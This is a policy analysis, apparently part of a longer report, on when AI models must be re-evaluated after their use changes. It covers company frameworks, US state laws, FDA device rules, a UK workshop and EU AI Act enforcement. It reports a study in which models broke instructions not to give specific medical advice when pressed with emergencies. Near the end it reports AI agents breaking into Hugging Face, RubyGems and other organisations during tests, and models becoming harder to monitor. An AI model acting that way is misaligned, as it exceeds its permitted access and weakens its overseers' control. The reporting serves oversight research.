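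Anthropic has the clearest schedule for reassessment. It promises a risk report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available at the time. Unlike the EU code, it doesn't exempt unchanged models, so an old model with a new use has to appear in the next report. But Anthropic promises to cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, so the report could leave out the political consultants. The company says its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns.

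Changes in deployment are a common reason for new checks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies again when the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for example by letting customers train it further or releasing its parameters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

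Use is the least developed of the triggers. Anthropic comes closest to having a trigger based on use, because its table of dangers lists "capability or usage" thresholds. One of them concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A government department could bring an existing model across that threshold by giving it more important work, without any change to the model. Anthropic's promise of an extra analysis would not apply, because it concerns newly released models and those inside the company, so the change would have to wait for the next regular report.

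Google DeepMind's wording is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's promise that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The promise could cover a change in use, but it doesn't commit the company to act on one.

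OpenAI's November document describes monitoring and blocking safeguards for released models and a process for responding to incidents. These can stop a dangerous request or customer, but noticing that a million harmless requests amount to a new use is a different task. Each of the consultants' messages might look like ordinary campaign writing, and the danger would become clear only to somebody who looked at the whole campaign.

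### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow such a framework for managing catastrophic risks. After a model's release, they must review the framework at least once a year, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and publish a new report on a model when they release a substantially modified version of it.

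The law leaves most decisions about triggers to the developer. Each framework must describe what would lead the developer to update it, and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. No provision requires a new assessment just because people have found a new use for an unchanged model. The law also covers a narrower range of harms than the EU code. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

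New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Like SB 53, it would do little about models that give voting advice or rank job applicants.

SB 53 could still matter if a developer chose to promise in its framework that it would reassess a model after a major change in use. A developer that then failed to do so could be in breach of the law. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though they say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The possibility of a fine gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid wording that firmly commits the company to a reassessment.

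### How the frameworks deal with new risks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts to AI the risk management used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. One or two researchers first scored each framework, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

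The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps were ones that at least one competitor had begun to fill.

Some of the lowest scores were for finding risks that nobody had listed beforehand. No company scored above 10% on a process for discovering new kinds of risk through open-ended testing. Two other criteria concerned monitoring after release:

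| Criterion | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| A structured internal process for identifying new kinds of risk | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
| A way to add newly found risks to the company's risk models | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |

Meta did best because its framework describes regular exercises to look for new threats and commits the company to new tests for any it finds. Stelling and colleagues still think its process may miss dangers, because it starts only when a model can carry out a threat from beginning to end. A model that helped with half the steps of a new kind of fraud might not trigger the process.

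These scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company might watch closely for new dangers without saying so in its framework, or make detailed promises and ignore them. The criteria are also deliberately demanding, and the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the study. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers graded.

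A new use also doesn't always bring a new kind of risk. The consultants' campaign would bring a familiar one, which a company with no process for finding unknown risks might still recognise. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about how companies respond to changes in use. It does show that outsiders could not have learned from most of these companies' frameworks what would happen if monitoring found an unexpected danger.

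### Developers as judges of their own models

Critics of this approach point out that developers have a financial interest in the result. The political consultants are paying customers, and a developer that found their use too dangerous would have to turn them away. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the EU code each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. It also criticises how little the public gets to see, since developers need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

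The companies' internal rules leave many decisions to their leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the company's case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits important information. At OpenAI, according to Stelling and colleagues, leaders can act without the company's safety advisory group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

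Developers can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) introduced the first as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Under the earlier policy, the company had promised to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful company paused by itself, the least careful ones might take the lead. That reasoning may be right, but the public can't count on a voluntary trigger staying in place.

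Supporters reply that a developer can run the tests while somebody else checks its work. CSET points out that the code requires developers to define their acceptable levels of risk in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. The AI Office receives the full reports, apart from anything that national security law requires developers to remove, and outside evaluators get access to many of the models. CSET also says that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act, but the code's opening text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A regulator could therefore still challenge a developer that had followed the procedure but reached an unreasonable conclusion.

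Measure 7.2 may be the most useful part of this reply. It requires the developer to write down the conditions that would undermine its case, so an official can check whether one of them has come true without repeating any tests. How well this works depends on the wording, which the developer chooses. The developer and the AI Office can argue for months about what counts as "widespread political use", but the AI Office can ask for the figure if the report says that campaign messages will make up less than 1% of the text the model produces.

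## The view that sector regulators should judge a model by the work it does

Supporters of sector regulation want each field's regulator to decide when a model needs testing and what it must achieve, because judging its work takes expertise in that field. A developer can count how many people ask its model about chest pain, for example, but only someone with medical knowledge can tell whether the answers are good enough. The medical regulator would judge models that give medical advice, and the financial regulator would judge models that help decide on loans. Medicine has some of the most detailed rules of this kind.

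### The case from medicine

Suppose a man describes his chest pain to two programs. One is sold as a diagnostic tool, and the other is a general chat assistant whose terms exclude medical advice. Both tell him that he probably has indigestion and can wait until Monday. If he is having a heart attack, he is in the same danger whichever program he used. A rule based on how the maker describes its program would require testing the first but not the second.

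A medical regulator also has experience deciding what counts as good performance. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about chest pain, and 200 of them are having a heart attack. One version of the model misses ten of the heart attacks and sends 2,000 people to hospital unnecessarily. A more cautious version misses only two but sends 6,000 people unnecessarily. The choice between them depends on how crowded the hospitals are, what a delay does to a patient, and whether people will ignore a program that often raises false alarms. Medical regulators, unlike most software companies, already make such judgements about blood tests and heart monitors.

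US medical device law also requires re-evaluation after certain changes. In a letter clearing UpDoc, a diabetes app, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) explained that a company must submit a device again after a major change in its intended use, or after a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Changes that the FDA has approved in advance as part of a "predetermined change control plan" are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces these plans to a 2019 FDA proposal, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

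### How US law defines a medical device

All of this applies only to medical devices, which US law defines by their intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) quote the definition in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. It covers instruments intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and leaves out products that work mainly by chemical action, which are usually drugs.

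FDA regulations define a product's intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA infers this intent from outward evidence and doesn't have to prove what anyone privately had in mind. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, statements by the company's staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for something the company doesn't advertise. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, the company's knowledge that health professionals use it in a new way is not enough by itself to create a new intended use.

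General assistants stay outside the definition mainly because their developers don't present them as medical products. Weissman and colleagues write that most language models come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the FDA doesn't regulate them. But a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence, and the FDA could weigh it against the rest. The exception for use by professionals also fits consumer chatbots poorly, because the FDA never authorised them as devices and most of their users are not professionals. The FDA may therefore have more authority to act than it has used so far.

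Health features inside general assistants are a harder case. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) mentions the January launch of ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to material that users upload. OpenAI said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA ever challenged that claim, it would have to decide whether to give more weight to the company's statement or to the design of a product made for questions about people's own health.

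The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI would treat a feasible high-risk use as intended unless the provider had consistently excluded it. A provider that said nothing about such a use would therefore face a stricter rule than in the United States, where the FDA needs some positive evidence of a medical purpose. Companies plan around the FDA's requirement. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

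### When decision-support software is not a device

Some software stays outside FDA regulation even though it has an openly medical purpose. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support clinical decisions, provided they meet four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
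3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on them.

A program that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible causes of a patient's tiredness, with the relevant guidelines, could meet all four criteria. It would fail the first if it also analysed X-rays, the third if the company sold it to patients, and the fourth if it gave its conclusions without reasons.

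In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly. Software counted as a device if it gave a specific diagnosis, told the doctor which treatment to use, or was meant for emergencies, when a doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Under its more permissive guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, thinks the FDA has reversed its 2022 position on two uses in radiology. The STAT opinion piece warns that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

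The fourth criterion remains, and it suits language models badly. A model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still usefully check the explanation against the guidelines, but may not notice a symptom the model ignored.

The exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients, because the third criterion mentions only health professionals. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has treated decision support for patients and carers as a device, usually a regulated one. A company that openly sells a symptom checker to the public may therefore need FDA review, while a general assistant can answer the same questions without it. This gives companies a reason not to state what their products can be used for.

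### An experiment with instructions

A company that can't rely on a disclaimer to stop people asking medical questions might instead tell the model not to act as a medical device. Weissman and colleagues tested whether this works with the May and October 2024 versions of two general-purpose language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. They used five scenarios, in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry.

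In each scenario, the researchers first told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. It could therefore support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and it was not to give specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. Running each scenario five times gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They repeated everything with longer instructions that included 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

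The table gives the share of answers that contained the kind of specific advice that would make software a device under that guidance.

| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

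The instructions worked for routine questions but mostly failed in emergencies. The zeros for preventive care don't reflect that Llama-3 sometimes began to display specific advice and then replaced it with an apology. Adding the examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies, and when the intern pleaded, Llama-3 broke the rules more often with the examples than without them.

It is less clear that the advice was harmful. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it to be clinically appropriate, and a patient might have died if a model had refused to suggest naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. However, in their table of recommendations, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. A regulator would need to score whether the advice was right separately from whether it was specific.

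The models are also old, and the researchers tried only two ways of instructing them. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and a company can add filters outside the model. Some of the specific advice that counted against the models here would also be acceptable under the 2026 guidance, though probably not much of the advice given in emergencies. The experiment does show that a company's written statement of purpose can poorly describe what its model will do, which is a problem for any law that starts from that statement.

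Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might need a way to authorise decision support that isn't tied to one medical condition. It could also assess the company instead of each product, although they say it is uncertain whether this would guarantee safe and effective products.

### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

Sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had received FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. But after the FDA published a discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI.

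The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat to the software's UpDoc Agent. A health professional sets the treatment plan, and the software calculates insulin doses from it. The clearance letter, its attached summary and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* do not mention a language model. The approved change plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

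Only other accounts mention the language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes it as handling the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4.

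If its maker's account is right, the FDA has therefore cleared a product that contains a language model. But the public records don't show that the agency evaluated the model, and nothing in them authorises the model to choose a dose. The spokesperson may have meant that the FDA had not authorised any product as a generative AI device, which would fit these records.

A language model can be dangerous even in this limited role. If a patient says "fifteen units" and the model records fifty, the algorithm may calculate correctly from a wrong number. The maker tested the software and had patients and health professionals try it, but did no clinical testing. The change plan covers changes such as new types of insulin and new ways to enter data, but none of its categories explicitly includes replacing a language model. If a supplier changed the model, UpDoc would probably have to decide for itself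 whether the change was significant enough to require a new submission.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The August paper, which covers this problem among many others, is a request for comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 and changes no rules. The FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't consider whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to turn it into guidance.

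The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports, for example, that the agency considers suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy low-risk and telling a patient how to adjust insulin high-risk, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive.

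#### Testing competence

No tester can try everything that patients might type into a medical chatbot. The FDA therefore borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without facing every case they will meet. A device would first take standard tests of its medical knowledge, safety, communication and reliability. It would then have to perform in more realistic conditions, such as running in a clinic with its answers hidden from the staff or talking to actors playing patients. Only some devices would need a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

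Some of the tests directly concern unanticipated uses. Testers would try to draw a device away from its purpose with trick questions, emotional pressure or long conversations. A device would also fail if it refused too many proper questions. In the chest-pain example, sending everyone to hospital would count as a harm.

These tests need a clear boundary around intended use, which chatbots often lack. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as one of the starting points of the FDA's paper. A conversation may begin with general information about diabetes and end with an instruction to take less insulin, without any single message clearly marking the change. The FDA therefore proposes to assess whole conversations. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, so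 the developer of a general assistant can't tell from it whether any of the proposals apply.

#### Monitoring and the model underneath

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with more monitoring for higher risks. The options include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics welcomes this exchange because premarket studies are expensive and test only one version of a product. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, and its author had been urging the FDA to consider the idea since 2024. A weakness of the exchange is that patients bear the extra uncertainty until monitoring finds a problem.

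The FDA is already trying something similar. According to MedTech Dive, its TEMPO pilot allows some digital health products to be released without prior authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

It is undecided who should monitor the general-purpose model that a medical product is built on. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA's paper suggests that monitoring may have to cover that model as well as the manufacturer's own. But another company often supplies the general-purpose model and may change it without warning. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such changes.

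A maker can detect many changes to the supplier's model even if the supplier tells it nothing. It could put the same 500 questions to its product every night and investigate if the number of bad answers rose from about 10 to 30. But the fixed questions would not reveal a change in how people use the product. If patients began asking a diabetes app about their depression, the nightly results could stay the same for months. The clinicians' review of real conversations is more likely to catch this, if the sample includes conversations outside the app's purpose.

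#### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health care providers and device companies had sent hundreds of comments. Much of the disagreement is about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the tools' safety and performance to be the responsibility of technology companies, which they say are best equipped to evaluate them.

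The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging software by how independently it acts and the consequences of its errors. But the Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. That would leave the regulatory status of most general assistants unchanged.

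Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### A British exercise on intended purpose

UK law also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's intended purpose, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has examined how well this works for language models. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a discussion the agency held on 5 February 2026 as part of its programme for trying out rules on medical AI. The participants came from regulators, the National Health Service, industry and universities, and included patient representatives. They had to find wording that separates medical from non-medical AI, decide what evidence should support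 a stated purpose, identify early signs that a product's use is expanding, and consider how to control that expansion.

The participants worked with two real products. TORTUS listens to consultations and writes clinical notes, and its maker has registered it in the lowest risk class. They had to decide when help with notes becomes help with diagnosis. Numan presents its AI health coach as a wellness tool and was planning to add personalised explanations of blood tests. Participants thought the coach might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's results.

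Participants found it hard to separate lifestyle advice from medical advice because the difference depended on context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They also disliked relying on disclaimers. They thought that if a model tells users they have a disease, its regulatory status should depend on its actual function and risks, whatever the manufacturer says it intended. This is close to the view that regulators should judge a model by the work it does.

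Participants were less concerned about a model that outputs "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. That distinction seems unreliable, since a language model may output "may have" in one answer and "have" in the next, and a frightened patient may react the same way to both. The FDA's proposal to judge how directive an answer is in substance would keep a product's legal status from depending on one word.

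Participants suggested that manufacturers monitor customer reviews and their own performance data for signs of unintended use. Patients may not realise that a product has gone beyond what its maker tested, so participants wanted outside clinicians and the health system to act as "smoke detectors". They also proposed that makers of non-medical products publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product isn't a medical device and how they stop it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce such statements.

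The workshop participants recognised that strict limits on regulated products can create a problem, because patients may turn to a general assistant if a medical app refuses too many questions. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would protect some patients, but people without easy access to a doctor would lose a source of information, and companies that sell regulated products would lose a competitor. The MHRA stresses that the report is not its policy, and the opinions of informed people at a workshop are not evidence of how patients behave.

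### Gaps between regulators

Critics object that relying on sector regulators leaves gaps. No product regulator was responsible for the voting advice chatbots gave before the Dutch election, so the data protection authority tested it. Gaps also exist within medicine. Consumer chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive, and so are some wellness functions. Dexcom, for example, added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness advice, and said this didn't require an FDA submission.

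A single conversation with a general assistant can also cover fields that different regulators oversee. Someone who has lost a job might ask how to delay a loan payment, why they can't sleep and whether to stop taking an antidepressant. A financial regulator and a medical regulator could each examine part of the conversation, but both could fail to notice that the model had missed signs of a crisis.

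Supporters can reply that these gaps come from how the laws define each field. A legislature could tell the medical regulator to look at what a product does as well as what its maker claims. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Such a change in the law would cover the assistant from the chest-pain example but not voting advice, so some other authority would still need the power to test uses that belong to no sector.

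Such a change would also make a medical regulator responsible for general assistants with hundreds of millions of users. If every assistant that answered a health question needed clearance, developers might block such questions. A threshold based on, for example, how many people rely on an assistant for diagnosis would help, but somebody would have to measure that use and decide what counts as diagnosis.

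### Repeated tests of the same model

Sector regulation can also mean testing the same model many times. Suppose 40 medical products use one model, and its developer updates it four times a year. If the makers retest every product after each update, they will run 160 rounds of tests a year. Any tests by banks and schools would add to that total.

Much of this repetition is useful, because it tests each finished device as patients or doctors will use it, which is what the FDA wants. But makers could share the information about the model itself. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a developer would confidentially describe its model's design, training data, known failures in health care and how it will announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this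 to how a gel capsule maker can give the FDA details that it keeps from the drug companies that buy its capsules.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that this would let developers take part in device regulation without becoming responsible for a particular device. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It also could not be complete, because developers typically don't know everything in their training data, as the FDA observed in a 2024 summary for its advisers.

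The FDA is also considering shared tests, which would let it compare products and mean that makers don't each have to design their own. But the master file depends on developers who, as the FDA acknowledges, have "limited incentive to disclose". A large hospital supplier may be able to demand notice of updates in its contract, while a start-up with a few hundred patients will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

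## The view that public authorities should order or carry out new evaluations

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice through the chat windows open to any customer, so it couldn't find out why the models favoured two parties. It asked the companies to stop giving such advice but did not order them to. Supporters of public evaluation want authorities to be able to demand a developer's records, test a released model for a new use in any field, and require changes if the results are bad.

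### Why developers may not look for trouble

Testing a new use costs a developer money, and a bad result may force it to restrict a use that its customers like. Under the EU code, a developer's time to update its risk report starts only when it becomes aware of the problem, so it can delay the update by not studying the new use. The code requires monitoring, but developers can largely choose how to do it.

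A harm can also be too rare in each product for any one integrator to notice. Suppose 500 products run on the same model, each has 2,000 conversations a month with people in distress, and the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. Each integrator would have about two bad conversations a month and might attribute them to chance. An authority that collected reports from all 500 would see about 1,000 a month. The developer might be able to find the same pattern, but without an authority nobody could check whether it had looked.

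*Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) is an early statement of this argument. It holds that harms from general-purpose models are correlated across sectors and uses, so the US needs oversight of these models after release in addition to its existing sector regulators. This might require a new federal agency, which would monitor and investigate harms that appear across many uses. The agency would also hold developers responsible when their decisions cause harm in other companies' products.

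Only a public body, or a court in a lawsuit, can compel a developer to provide access. A university studying a model's answers about suicide can test the public version, but the developer can refuse to share its usage records or a version without safeguards. The developer is most likely to refuse when it expects an embarrassing result.

In Europe, supporters now mostly want the EU to use powers it already has. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the European Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.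 Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, similarly told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Commission's AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and technical experts.

The letter's evidence concerns cyberattacks and loss of control over models. It only indirectly supports re-evaluating models for new uses, because a use such as emotional support can spread for months without anything that looks like an incident.

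### From a signal to a recall under the AI Act

Five articles of the AI Act set out how the Commission can move from a first warning about a model to its withdrawal. The Commission doesn't have to go through every step.

| Step | Who starts it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | An integrator | Reasons to think that the developer has broken the Act |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic risk |
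| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission, sometimes at the panel's request | A need for the information to assess compliance or to support the panel's work |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | That the information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or that it is investigating systemic risks at EU level |
| Required measures (Article 93) | The Commission | That the measures are necessary and appropriate, with an extra condition for orders to reduce a risk |

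Suppose a company that sells campaign software running on a general-purpose model notices the political consultants from the earlier example using the model to manipulate voters.

#### Complaints and alerts

The company can complain to the AI Office. Under *Article 89*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it must describe the facts and explain which provisions the developer has broken and why. A worrying new use is not enough, so the company would have to argue, for example, that the developer had neglected its duty to assess systemic risks. It would also have to give its name when complaining about its supplier, since the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is confidential but not anonymous.

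Deployers and users can't use this channel. The public has a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes breaches of developers' duties for general-purpose models. People who work with a developer or deployer can report possible violations anonymously through a whistleblower tool. A voter who received one of the manipulative messages would have no formal way to start a case against the model's developer.

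The scientific panel is better placed to respond to a new use because it can act even if nobody has broken a rule. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires only a reasoned alert with the relevant facts. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority to issue an alert.

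The panel can also flag a model that the Commission has not yet classed as a systemic risk. The Act's criteria for that classification include how many businesses and individuals use the model. A model could therefore come under the stricter duties because it had become widely used, even if its abilities had not changed.

#### Requests and evaluations

The European Commission could ask the developer what it knows about its political customers, either on its own initiative or after a complaint or alert. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline for answering, and the possible fines for false or misleading answers.

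The AI Office could then test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance. For models already classed as a systemic risk, the office can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first showing that the developer has done anything wrong. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August, the European Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and source code. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' work, which the developer could otherwise use to see the test questions and adjust its model to pass.

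These rules mainly cover access to the model. An evaluator could use them to measure how persuasive the messages are, but would probably need a separate information request to learn how many campaigns are sending them.

#### Measures

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The article doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is a harsher step, but a court would probably expect strong evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

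None of these articles expressly lets the Commission order a developer to carry out a new evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission enforce Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation. But Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess their systemic risks. The Commission could fine a developer that failed to do this, or run the evaluation itself. Its power to carry out a new evaluation is therefore clearer than its power to order one.

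The implementing regulation contains one trigger that could cover a new use. The Commission can reopen a closed case against a developer when the systemic risks from the model change significantly, but this only helps if there was an earlier case.

The Commission would find it hard to use most of this route for voting advice or one employer's ranking of job applicants, because neither is likely to count as a systemic risk. It could still check whether the developer had met its other duties, but those don't include testing how well a model advises voters.

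### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluators' access, and how they monitor their models' use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because officials were already in close contact with them.

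Much of what followed concerned break-ins by AI agents. During tests over the summer, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

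OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

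These requests may lead to formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had so far only sent requests to the two companies and was still assessing their replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal tests, because the Act exempts research. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The dispute over internal tests matters less for new uses, since a model the public is using is already on the market.

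The incidents also exposed a weakness in reporting that does matter for new uses. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about its agents' attack in May on RubyGems, a software distribution service. Outside researchers made the attack public in September. If the AI Office can go months without a report of a break-in, it can easily miss a gradual change in what people ask a chatbot.

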